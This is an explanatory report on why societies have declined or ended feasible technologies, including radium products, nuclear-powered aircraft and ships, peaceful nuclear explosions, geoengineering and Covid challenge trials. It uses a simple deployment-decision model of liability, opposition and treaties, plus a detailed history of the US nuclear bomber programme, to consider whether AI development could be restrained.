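# Why societies decline to deploy feasible technologies, and what this implies for AI

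## What counts as declining a technology, and how often it happens

Societies do not use everything that their engineers can build. Some technologies worked in trials and attracted money and confident forecasts, but never came into general use. Others sold for years before governments or courts ended the trade. Historians and philosophers of technology have long studied such episodes, and in the 2020s researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) revisited them to ask whether a society can hold back a technology that powerful people want. Explanations usually involve economics, legal liability, public opposition or treaties. Three families of cases, all stemming from the discovery of radioactivity, show these mechanisms at work.

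Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. By the 1920s, companies were selling it to the public in luminous paint for watch and instrument dials, and in tonics that promised vigour and relief from many ailments. The tonics largely vanished in the 1930s, but radium paint stayed in use into the 1960s.

Nuclear-powered vehicles could potentially travel for months or years without refuelling. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 until President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. The first nuclear merchant ship, the American *Savannah*, operated for about ten years from 1962. West Germany and Japan tried one ship each.

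Peaceful nuclear explosions are nuclear detonations for a civil purpose such as excavation or gas extraction. The United States pursued them from 1957 to 1977 through Project Plowshare. Its promoters promised to dig harbours and a new canal across Central America for far less than conventional digging would cost, and to extract natural gas from rock that would not otherwise yield it. The Soviet Union ran a larger programme from 1965 to 1988.

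### Restraint, abandonment and degrees of feasibility

Deployment means putting a technology to regular use outside research and testing. Restraint means withholding or ending a technology because of harm, or feared harm, to people other than its backer. Abandonment means ending it because it did not work well enough or was unprofitable, even for its backer. The distinction matters because a company's decision to drop a product nobody buys is not evidence that a society can refuse something its backers want.

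Other writers define restraint differently. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, defines it as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment, and sets no condition on the motive. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, uses a narrower definition. It collects cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This is very close to this report's own definition of restraint.

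Technical feasibility is a matter of degree. A device may run as designed, do a useful job, and do that job at a price someone will pay. Radium paint met all three tests. Radium tonics sold without doing the job, so a market does not prove usefulness. Nuclear explosives worked and dug craters, including one almost 400 metres across in the Nevada desert, but they were never used to dig a US harbour. The nuclear-powered ship *Savannah* carried cargo but did not cover its costs. No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power, although an American bomber carried a running reactor in the 1950s while ordinary engines powered the plane. The further a technology fell short of doing a useful job at a price someone would pay, the weaker the case for treating its end as restraint, because its backers had less to give up.

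### The view that refusal fails in the long run

Many people who think about technology hold that refusing a technology only delays it. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds roughly that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that research elsewhere keeps improving instruments and understanding, until either an indirect route to a neglected capability opens up or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Funding decisions would therefore affect when and in what order capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually do.

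Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be consistent with physics but too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though the rest of science continues. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second case, so the conjecture implies that it will not happen.

Bostrom's conjecture claims less than talk of inevitability tends to assume. It concerns capabilities, and Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. The United States obtained the capability to excavate with nuclear explosives and then did not deploy it, which is compatible with the conjecture. The conjecture also sets no date, so a refusal that has held for fifty years, or for two hundred and fifty, does not count against it. For the same reason, it gives little guidance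 to someone deciding what to permit in the next decade.

Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, concedes that the conjecture fails if taken strictly, because a civilisation with finite time and resources cannot build every possible machine. In *Differential Technology Development*, he says the important question is whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability that some of its members, perhaps only a small group, want. He then reviews a long list of attempted bans and finds none that was completely effective. Controls on encryption software and recreational drugs largely failed. Bans on blinding laser weapons and human reproductive cloning have mostly held, though Sandberg attributes the success against cloning to very low demand. He thinks bans tend to work where the equipment is large, costly and visible, where few people want the technology, or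 where a single body decides and enforces.

The most prominent recent statement of the pessimistic view is *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI. In an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2025) argues that makers quickly lose control of their inventions once other people can copy and adapt them. Thomas Edison, for example, meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, but the public wanted music. Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. His historical evidence is a series of general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and give rise to further inventions. According to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's college, the book counts 24 of them, from fire onwards, and all of them spread across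 the world. Societies that held out, such as the Ottoman Empire with the printing press and Japan under the shoguns, eventually gave way.

In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, however, Suleyman (2023) wrote that containment looks impossible on its face but must nonetheless be possible. A review in Issues in Science and Technology notes that his book sets out ten steps towards it.

The perfect record of the 24 general-purpose technologies follows from how the list was drawn up. A technology counts as general-purpose only if it spreads everywhere, so the list could hardly contain one that people turned down. Harrison (2023) argues in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that fire, electricity and the printing press came from scattered tinkerers, or from people who lived before there were states, whereas a handful of very rich companies build the leading AI models. Who develops a technology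 affects how easily anyone can restrain it, so electricity may be a poor guide to AI. Harrison also asks how long the long run is. If Japan kept a technology out for centuries before giving way, the refusal still shaped the lives of many generations.

Some of the standard examples on both sides are also doubtful. Suleyman cites the Ottoman printing ban as a refusal that failed, while others cite it as one that lasted three hundred years. Sandberg reports that there is little evidence for a comprehensive ban, and that the story may owe more to European ideas of Ottoman backwardness than to fact.

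### Three surveys

Maas compiled the widest collection of cases, which he described as an unfinished survey of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment after development. He said many need much more analysis. He used judgement to rate how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it might carry over to advanced AI, and he called the strength ratings subjective.

Maas's published examples vary widely. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years before 1733 because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Early American motorists turned from electric cars to petrol ones partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited to touring. None of these cases is restraint in the sense of holding back to spare others harm. The "death dust" radiological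 weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up come closer, as do most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, although a state may drop a bomb programme for its own safety or budget as readily as to protect others. According to Verfassungsblog, Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". His count of 160 is therefore an upper limit on the refusals he has found so far, and the number of clear refusals is probably a good deal smaller.

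It also lacks a denominator. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who argued for considering a slowdown in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022), observed that the world barely pursues any technologies. If she is right, most unbuilt technologies don't exist because nobody cared enough to build them, and counting them tells us little about how often societies refuse one.

AI Impacts took the opposite approach and studied three cases closely. For each, its researcher Jeffrey Heninger asked how much value the decision-makers had passed up. The project found candidate cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked the promising ones. Cases chosen this way can establish that people have resisted large temptations, but not how often.

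For nuclear power, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) put the loss to some countries at billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, along with thousands or tens of thousands of lives. The American figure rests on a short calculation. The United States generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Suppose that a fifth of this moved from coal to nuclear plants, and that under different regulation nuclear electricity would cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal:

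0.2 × 4 billion MWh × $20 per MWh = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also avert some 20,000 deaths a year. But the $20 is a rounded judgement based on estimates that disagree widely, and one way of deriving it assumes that American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are a quarter of American ones. Compared with natural gas, which has displaced much American coal, the direct saving is marginal, and the averted deaths fall to about 2,000 a year. The German estimate is firmer because it rests on an economic study of an actual phase-out. Closing half the country's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to 1,100 additional deaths a year, while saving $0.2 billion on waste and accident risk. The Italian estimate relies on a remark by a pro-nuclear government, not a neutral source, that giving up nuclear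 power had cost over €50 billion.

The American case also shows how restraint can look like abandonment. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and AI Impacts attributes the rise to increasingly strict safety rules. A utility that then declined to build was making an ordinary commercial decision, but if the rules existed to protect people living nearby, society had restrained the technology by making it more expensive. AI Impacts could not determine whether opponents of nuclear power had intended to raise costs or whether the regulator had no reason to care about them.

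The geoengineering figures are much larger and much more hypothetical. A second study under the same title, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), considers spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It compares direct costs of $1–10 billion a year with global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No single actor would receive close to that much. A large country might gain around $10 billion a year, a coastal city would do as well or better with levees, and an oil company would gain little. Before 2006 a taboo kept publications on the subject to one or two papers a year; by 2009 there were more than fifty. Since 2010 scientists have twice tried to run outdoor experiments, and neither went ahead, though the start-up Make Sunsets began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022, according to Noema's *Inside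 Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at scale, and the estimated benefits assume it would.

In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease in daily life. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from forgoing such trials for Covid-19 at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that these trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life. The upper figure is eight times the lower, so the whole range comes from the number of months, which is open to dispute. In October 2020 the US regulator told manufacturers to gather two months of safety data on half of their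 participants, and this requirement held up approval more than the wait for evidence that the vaccines worked. Infecting volunteers sooner would have helped only if the regulator had also accepted safety data from a separate trial. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traces three major efforts to set up such studies in 2020 and 2021. The British one began in March 2021, after the first vaccines were already in use.

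AI Impacts itself identifies the main weakness of all three studies, which is that a large benefit to the world tempts only those who can capture it. Pfizer could not have charged the world for the lives saved by an earlier vaccine, and most of the gain from cleaner air goes to people who don't own power stations. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* leaves open whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was closer to $10 billion, the cases still show restraint despite a large financial incentive, but not that norms and regulators can stop a backer who expects to make $1 trillion.

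In his survey, Harrison looked for technologies with commercial or strategic backing comparable to AI's, where protest might have contributed to restraint. For each case, he estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of the outcome. His estimates were 30–60 points for the cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment; 30–50 for Europe's near-halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s; 10–30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out; and 1–15 for Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Harrison disclosed that he spent two to four hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests. The ranges are one person's judgement, and he calls them confidence intervals only in a loose sense.

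Harrison first defined the influence of protest as 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have happened anyway. A reader pointed out that this treats the outcome as certain once people protested, just because it occurred. Suppose a government had a 60% chance of closing its reactors without protests and a 70% chance with them. Protest added 10 percentage points, but the formula gives 40. The formula overstates the effect by the probability that the protests would fail, which nobody knows. Harrison accepted the point and redefined influence as the difference between the probabilities with and without protest. This is the right quantity, but both probabilities have to be guessed because history cannot be rerun, and a few hours' reading is weak support for either guess. His figures also do not give a success rate for protest in general, because he picked cases in which protest might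 have mattered.

### Missing refusals and false ones

Maas argues that the historical record understates how often societies have held back from a technology. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but rarely a machine that nobody built. Many decisions against a technology left no public documents. Even where documents exist, hindsight distorts how people read them. Because the technology is absent today, they assume that it was never practical and that its sponsors knew this.

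Restraint can produce the evidence for that assumption. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, and AI Impacts suggests that the shortage of new reactors after about 1970 interrupted this learning in nuclear power. Decades later, reactors look uncompetitive, and an observer may conclude that they always were. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering cite the lack of evidence on its safety while also opposing the experiments that would supply it.

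Anyone collecting examples of refusal is liable to make the opposite error and count failures as refusals. Military weather control is a good test case because authors differ on why it ended. The United States seeded clouds over Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy roads. Maas credits treaties with ending such programmes, but the convention against hostile environmental modification dates from 1977, five years after the operation stopped. Harrison reports that the operation stopped two days after a journalist exposed it. Sandberg lists the convention among the more successful bans, but says in the same passage that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable, which suggests that the military gave up little. Research described by Maastricht University (2019) found that Americans kept seeding clouds on a small scale to fight drought after the federal government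 had withdrawn most of its money.

Sources differ on whether Project Plowshare counts as declining a technology. AI Impacts lists nuclear explosions in construction among its plausible but uninvestigated cases of resisted temptation. Harrison leaves the programme out of his survey because, according to a historian's account from 1995, it ended mainly through rising costs, poor commercial prospects and a fading geopolitical rationale, and public protest mattered less. Settling the disagreement requires knowing who still wanted the explosions when each project stopped, and how much of their cost came from the need to protect other people.

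## How the four mechanisms change a decision to deploy

Whether the end of a programme counts as restraint or abandonment depends on what its backer still stood to gain, and on who would have borne the harm. A simple formula keeps these quantities apart. Treat deployment as a choice by one developer, which may be a company or a government agency, between a technology and the best other use of the same money and staff. The developer deploys when

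(1 − q)(B − C − λpH) − K > A.

B is the revenue the developer expects, and C is the cost of building and running the technology. Serious harm to other people has probability p and size H, and the developer must pay a share λ of the expected harm, pH. K is the cost of seeking permission, and q is the chance that a regulator, court or town refuses it. A is the value of the alternative.

Take an invented case, in millions of dollars. Revenue is 100 and cost 60. There is a 10% chance of harm worth 500, and the developer expects to pay a tenth of it. Permission costs 5 and is certain to come. The alternative is worth 20. Deploying is then worth

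(1 − 0)(100 − 60 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 500) − 5 = 30,

and the developer goes ahead. The expected harm is 50, but the developer counts only 5 of it. If it had to count all 50, the result would be −15.

| Case | What changes | Value of deploying | Value of alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | nothing | 30 | 20 | deploy |
| Substitute | A rises to 35 | 30 | 35 | stop |
| Liability | λ rises to 0.5 | 10 | 20 | stop |
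| Opposition | q rises to 0.5, K to 10 | 7.5 | 20 | stop |
| Rival deploys (λ at 0.5) | A falls to 5 | 10 | 5 | deploy |
| Kept agreement (λ at 0.5) | A returns to 20 | 10 | 20 | stop |
| Liability, firm with 100 to lose | λ rises to 0.5, payment capped at 100 | 25 | 20 | deploy |

### Substitutes and costs

If the developer finds another way of doing the job that earns 35, it drops the technology. This is abandonment, because the danger to other people is the same as before and played no part in the decision. If a competitor owns the substitute, B falls instead because customers leave, and once revenue falls below 90 the developer does better elsewhere.

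A substitute also makes the other mechanisms more effective. The developer has to bear a 0.3 share of the harm before it decides not to deploy when the alternative is worth 20, but only a 0.14 share when the alternative is worth 28.

Rising costs are harder to classify, as with the American reactors. If safety rules raise C from 60 to 75, deploying is worth only 15 and the developer stops. Telling restraint from abandonment then requires dividing C into the cost of making the technology work and the cost of making it safe for others.

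### Liability

In the example, raising λ to 0.5 is enough to stop the developer. In practice this share is often low. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives several reasons. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or a lawsuit may cost them more than they could win. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not to have caused the loss, so a factory that raises a town's cancer rate by a fifth may never pay for a single case. Some legal doctrines also cap damages. Courts can in principle offset a low chance of liability by increasing damages. If only one harm in ten leads to a judgment, they can award ten times the loss in that case.

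The legal rule also matters a great deal. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. A careful developer then faces a λ of zero and may deploy even when the remaining harm outweighs the benefits. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

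Liability can make a technology safer without preventing its deployment. Suppose the developer could spend another 5 to cut the chance of harm from 10% to 1%. With λ at 0.1, this would save only 4.5 in expected damages, so the developer does not take the precaution. With λ at 0.5, it saves 22.5, so the developer takes the precaution and deploys, and the result is 27.5. Higher liability prevents deployment only where no such precaution is available at a tolerable price.

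Unlike harm to strangers, harm to customers can lower B without a lawsuit, because customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it. Customers who underestimate the danger, as buyers of radium tonics did, buy too much. Shavell shows that strict liability corrects this by adding the expected harm to the price.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability has much less effect on a developer that could not pay the judgment. Suppose the firm has only 100 to lose. With λ at 0.5 it would owe 250 after an accident, but it would hand over 100 and close. Its expected payment is therefore 10, not 25:

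100 − 60 − 10 − 5 = 25.

The firm deploys, and it would still deploy if λ rose to 1 or the courts awarded ten times the loss, because its assets already cap what it can pay. With these figures, any firm with assets below 150 will deploy whatever the courts do.

Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Because the utility can never pay more than its assets, it may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely. In the invented case, a firm with only 50 to lose would refuse even the precaution costing 5, since that would save it at most 4.5.

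Such firms also have little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory. At a fair price, cover for the judgment of 250 costs 25, which brings the value of deploying back down to 10, the same as for a rich firm. But the insurer must be able to see how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, the insured firm loses nothing by being careless, and in Shavell's model it takes no care at all.

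The other remedies also have drawbacks. A government could require firms to hold assets equal to the harm they might cause, but this shuts out some that could easily pay for the expected harm. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, while the expected harm is only $100,000. Courts can make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause, which helps if the parent has money and control. The threat of prison may deter managers who do not fear bankruptcy, though criminal penalties are expensive to impose.

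There is good evidence that some firms take more risks because bankruptcy would limit what they pay for damage. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to carry insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the rule substantially improved environmental outcomes and reduced production among small firms. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water-protection rules, large drillers showed no meaningful change, and the small firms with the worst records left the market. This is what we would expect if small firms had been counting on bankruptcy. But insurers in Texas could judge a driller partly by its safety history, which they could not do for the developer of a new technology.

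Even a large company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Above that level, compulsory insurance cannot cover the damages a company is unable to pay.

### Opposition and permission

Opponents can make refusal more likely and the application more expensive. With q at 0.5 and K at 10, deploying is worth 0.5 × 35 − 10 = 7.5. This somewhat understates the value of applying, because the formula assumes that a refused developer also loses the alternative. If the developer could still turn to the alternative, applying would be worth 17.5, which is still less than the 20 from choosing the alternative at the start.

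Refusal accounts for most of the effect. Doubling K alone leaves 25, so the developer continues, whereas raising q alone leaves 12.5, so the developer stops. Opponents also don't need to fully persuade any single body. If a project needs the consent of three bodies, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is only 51%.

Potential profit matters too. If expected revenue were 200 instead of 100, the same opposition would leave 57.5, and the developer would keep applying until the chance of refusal reached about 78%. Opposition that ends a marginal project may therefore barely slow one that is expected to be very profitable.

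Unlike a lawsuit, a regulator's refusal comes before the harm and works equally well on a firm that couldn't pay damages. But the regulator may know less about the risks than the developer does. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best.

### Rivals and agreements

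Treaties matter when one developer's choice depends on another's. With λ still at 0.5, deploying is worth 10 and holding back is worth 20. If a rival deploys and takes customers or military advantage from anyone who waits, the value of holding back, A, may fall to 5. The developer then deploys, although both would have been better off if neither had. If they agree to hold back and keep the agreement, A returns to 20 and the developer holds back.

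*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) sets out the standard account of the nuclear arms race, in which China's bomb gave India a reason to want one, and India's 1974 nuclear explosion gave Pakistan a reason too.

An agreement is harder to keep when the reward for breaking it is larger. If deploying alone is worth only 10, neither side gains by cheating, and each needs only assurance that the other will comply. Now suppose that being the only seller raises revenue to 115, so that cheating is worth 25 and compliance 20. Each side then does better by deploying, whatever the other does, and both end up with 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. To prevent it, the parties need more than a promise. They need verification, which is a way to check that others are keeping the agreement, and a penalty for breaking it. The penalty must exceed 5 if inspectors catch every cheat,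 or 10 if they catch half.

An agreement of this kind does not stop a developer who would have deployed anyway. With λ at 0.1, deploying is worth 30, so the developer still deploys when the agreement restores the value of the alternative to 20. To stop that developer, its government would have to write the treaty into domestic law and refuse permission, setting q to 1.

### Stopping a technology worth having

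The same mechanisms can also stop technologies that do more good than harm. With H reduced to 100 and the rest of the starting case unchanged, deploying would be worth 25, more than the alternative, even if the developer paid for all the expected harm. But if q is 0.5, K is 10 and the developer pays its usual tenth of the harm, deploying is worth only 9.5, so the developer stops.

Liability can also be too high. If courts charge a firm for harm it did not cause, λ rises above 1. When λ is 2, the value of deploying this safer technology is 15, and the developer abandons it.

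Regulators have a particular reason to err in this direction. AI Impacts points out that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit for approvals that go well and rarely hold anyone responsible for blocking something useful. In the formula, q then depends on p and H but hardly at all on B. B also includes only the developer's revenue, so it leaves out benefits that users or bystanders receive without paying. So when opponents, courts or regulators stop a technology, that does not show that its harms outweighed its benefits.

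### What the formula leaves out

Governments seldom have the single decision-maker and single set of interests that the formula assumes. Sagan argues that nuclear weapons also serve as tools in domestic politics and bureaucratic struggles, and as symbols of a country's modernity and identity. A laboratory may campaign for a programme that brings it money and staff, even if the programme is not worth it for the state. The programme may then end because a rival agency won the budget, even though the programme's costs and dangers have not changed. A later comparison of cases, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that security considerations shape both the domestic politics and the norms. If so, politics and norms are less separate from security as explanations than Sagan suggests.

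Breaking a norm can also lead to losses that don't appear in a budget. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had infected volunteers with Covid-19 in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it might have lost its standing among doctors and even its ability to continue as a company. A strong norm may also keep anyone from weighing the gains against the losses at all.

Adding prestige to B and the penalty for breaking a taboo to C would let an analyst make the formula fit any outcome, because nobody has independent figures for either.

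Developers also act on their own estimate of the danger. With λ at 0.5, a developer who believes the chance of harm is 1% when it is 10% will value deployment at 32.5 instead of 10. Trout expects such overconfidence to be common in young industries with many start-ups.

### Four tests of what ended a programme

Several pressures usually bear on a programme at once, and people later disagree about which one mattered. Political scientists call the close study of evidence within a single case process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) classifies such evidence by what it can prove. Failing a "hoop" test rules an explanation out, but passing does not confirm it. "Smoking-gun" evidence confirms an explanation, though its absence does not rule the explanation out. "Straw in the wind" evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less likely.

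**Timing** is a hoop test. It can rule a mechanism out, but passing it proves little, because many things happen before any decision. A mechanism cannot have ended a programme that had already stopped, so the environmental modification convention is not the reason cloud seeding over Vietnam ended. The relevant date is when the developer came to expect the change, since a company may withdraw a product while a bill is still before parliament.

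Stated reasons are often only weak evidence of why a decision was made. A company may cite safety when it drops a product that was losing money, and a government may cite the budget when it gives in to protesters. Private papers from the time are better evidence. For example, a board minute recording that the directors cancelled a project because no insurer would cover it would be nearly conclusive.

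Comparing countries can help explain why one gave up a technology and another kept it. If both had the same cheap substitute, the substitute alone cannot explain the difference. AI Impacts notes that France accepts nuclear power stations much more readily than Italy, although reactors work the same way in both. Such comparisons are difficult because countries differ in many respects at once and also copy one another.

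Asking what would have happened without a given mechanism is the most direct test of its effect, but also the least certain, because the answer is an estimate. The test can also mislead. Suppose the alternative is worth 35 and λ is 0.5. The developer would still stop if only the substitute or only the liability were removed, so the test implies that neither was a cause, although each was sufficient. Suppose instead that the alternative is worth 26 and λ is 0.2. Deploying is worth 25, so the developer stops, but it would have continued if either the substitute or the liability had been removed. Both were necessary, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts that rival explanations need not exclude one another. For a programme that ended under several pressures, finding the smallest set of changes that would have kept it going is more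 useful than picking a single cause.

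## Cost and substitutes: nuclear-powered aircraft, ships and cars

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, engineers put nuclear reactors into submarines, warships, icebreakers and cargo ships, and tried to put them into aircraft. Reactors still power submarines, aircraft carriers and icebreakers, but not cargo ships or crewed aircraft. Cost and the quality of the alternatives explain much more of this difference than danger does, since an accident with any of these reactors could harm bystanders.

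### How a reactor drives a jet engine

The United States spent fifteen years trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The General Accounting Office's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), an audit for Congress, found that the programme was still at the research stage when it ended and that the contractors had not built a prototype aircraft.

A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and expels it through a nozzle to push the aircraft forward. A nuclear jet engine heats the air with a reactor instead. Uranium holds more than a million times as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, so such an aircraft could in principle stay in the air for as long as its crew could endure.

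In a direct-cycle engine, the compressor forces air straight through the reactor core, where the fuel elements heat it on its way to the turbine. General Electric worked on this design, which it expected to be relatively simple, dependable and easy to service (Thornton and Rothstein, *Comprehensive Technical Report General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 1962). Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the core to a heat exchanger. A second loop of liquid metal carries the heat to radiators inside the jet engine, so the air never passes through the reactor.

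Each design had a serious weakness. Air absorbs heat poorly, so the direct cycle needed a large core and therefore a large, heavy shield. Liquid metal allowed a smaller core and a lighter shield. But in a 1959 assessment quoted by GAO, the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactors, noted that nobody had yet used the chosen coolant in a reactor and that Pratt & Whitney had never built one.

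The shield was the hardest part to make small. Each layer of a given thickness stops the same fraction of the radiation that reaches it. If 2 centimetres of lead cuts gamma rays to 37% of their strength, a reasonable round figure, then cutting them a millionfold takes about 28 centimetres. A reactor with half the power needs only 1.4 centimetres less. Around a core one metre across, 28 centimetres of lead weighs about 17 tonnes. Around a core half as wide, with an eighth of the volume, it still weighs more than 6 tonnes. Neutrons require further layers of lighter material, such as water or plastic. A large ship can carry this weight much more easily than an aircraft, which has to lift it.

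Designers tried to save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew. That left the rest of the aircraft exposed to strong radiation, so contractors spent money testing whether tyres, oils, insulation and electronics could survive it. Mechanics would have needed remote-controlled equipment to service the engines.

A crash could also scatter fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium, over people living nearby. A casing strong enough to survive the impact would have added still more weight. In the direct cycle, even a normal flight could release some radioactivity, because any crack in a fuel element's coating would let fission products into the exhaust.

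### The American aircraft programme, 1946–1961

In May 1946, the Air Force hired the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation to study whether nuclear flight was feasible. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney took over in 1951. On 31 January 1956, according to Thornton and Rothstein, General Electric ran an aircraft engine on reactor heat for the first time, using a modified version of an existing jet engine on a test stand. In tests between November 1960 and January 1961, the company started two engines and brought them up to normal operating speed on nuclear heat alone. Earlier experiments had needed chemical fuel to start.

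By June 1961 the programme had cost about $1,040 million, more than $10 billion in today's money. Of this, $839 million went on operations and $201 million on buildings and equipment. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission each paid roughly half, and the Navy contributed $14 million.

The programme's goals kept changing. GAO counted eight phases between April 1952 and March 1961. The government began with a plan to demonstrate nuclear flight, scaled back to applied research a year later, and then ordered work on a bomber, Weapon System 125-A. After cancelling that bomber in December 1956, it ran the programme for about two months with no plan to fly. In 1958 it adopted the idea of a missile-carrying aircraft that would stay in the air continuously, and in July 1959 it returned to research. Facilities worth $17 million got little or no use, including an $8 million building in Idaho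 that was meant for testing flight engines but was used only for storage.

GAO concluded that a project this complex could not reach its goal efficiently without more stable objectives. The Air Force agreed in general, but said its planners had repeatedly compared what engineers could achieve with what the service needed, and had changed the goal each time the answer changed. On that account, the shifting goals resulted partly from weak demand. Steadier management might have produced a flight sooner, but it would not have given the Air Force a stronger reason to want the aircraft.

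The military case for nuclear-powered aircraft weakened as the alternatives improved. The Air Force's ballistic missile programme had started in 1946, at about the same time as the nuclear aircraft programme. By the end of 1960, the United States had intercontinental missiles on alert and missile-armed submarines on patrol. Ordinary bombers had also improved, and tanker aircraft could refuel them in flight, which reduced the value of an engine that never needed refuelling. In 1959 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told Congress that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over chemically fuelled ones. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, wrote in July of that year that the nuclear aircraft programme was still at least four years from a reactor and engine "which can just barely fly".

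On 28 March 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to end the nuclear-powered aircraft programme. He said that after nearly fifteen years the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". Cancellation would save $35 million in the next year's defence budget and at least $1 billion that the government would otherwise have to spend before the first experimental flight. The outgoing Eisenhower administration had already proposed halving the budget and keeping only one of the two engines, without specifying which. The materials and reactor research continued on a smaller scale.

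### Restraint or abandonment?

Kennedy's stated reasons would be weak evidence on their own, but other evidence supports them. York and the Deputy Secretary had made the same case two years earlier, when they had no cancellation to justify. The timing is also consistent with those reasons, because missiles entered service shortly before the programme ended.

Fear of accidents did raise costs. The Air Force had planned to test-fly the aircraft from the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor station in Idaho, and had spent $780,000 on designs for the base. In December 1958 the commissioners decided not to allow flight tests there or at any other site they controlled. An earlier review group had already recommended a base on the coast or an island, and in 1960 the Pentagon wrote that studies of radioactive releases would guide the choice of a new site. This suggests the main concern was danger to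 people on the ground. An important set of reactor experiments also started about 18 months after General Electric's staff were ready to begin them in December 1952. GAO thought the delay might have come from a dispute between the company and the commission over who would pay for an accident.

Neither problem ended the programme. The search for another base continued, and the company eventually did the experiments. NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) attributes the end of American and Soviet work on nuclear-powered bombers to safety concerns. Documents from the time point more strongly to poor performance and better substitutes in the American case. Even if the aircraft had posed no danger to people on the ground, it would have needed a heavy shield for its crew and would have had to compete with missiles.

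The programme had supporters to the end. The Air Force's chief of staff, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, General Electric and the congressional committee on atomic energy all favoured an early flight, which the committee argued would increase the world's confidence in American science. More than 7,000 people worked for the contractors when Kennedy cancelled the programme. But these supporters wanted the government to keep paying, and the government no longer thought the aircraft was worth the money. This was therefore abandonment, although part of the cost came from protecting other people.

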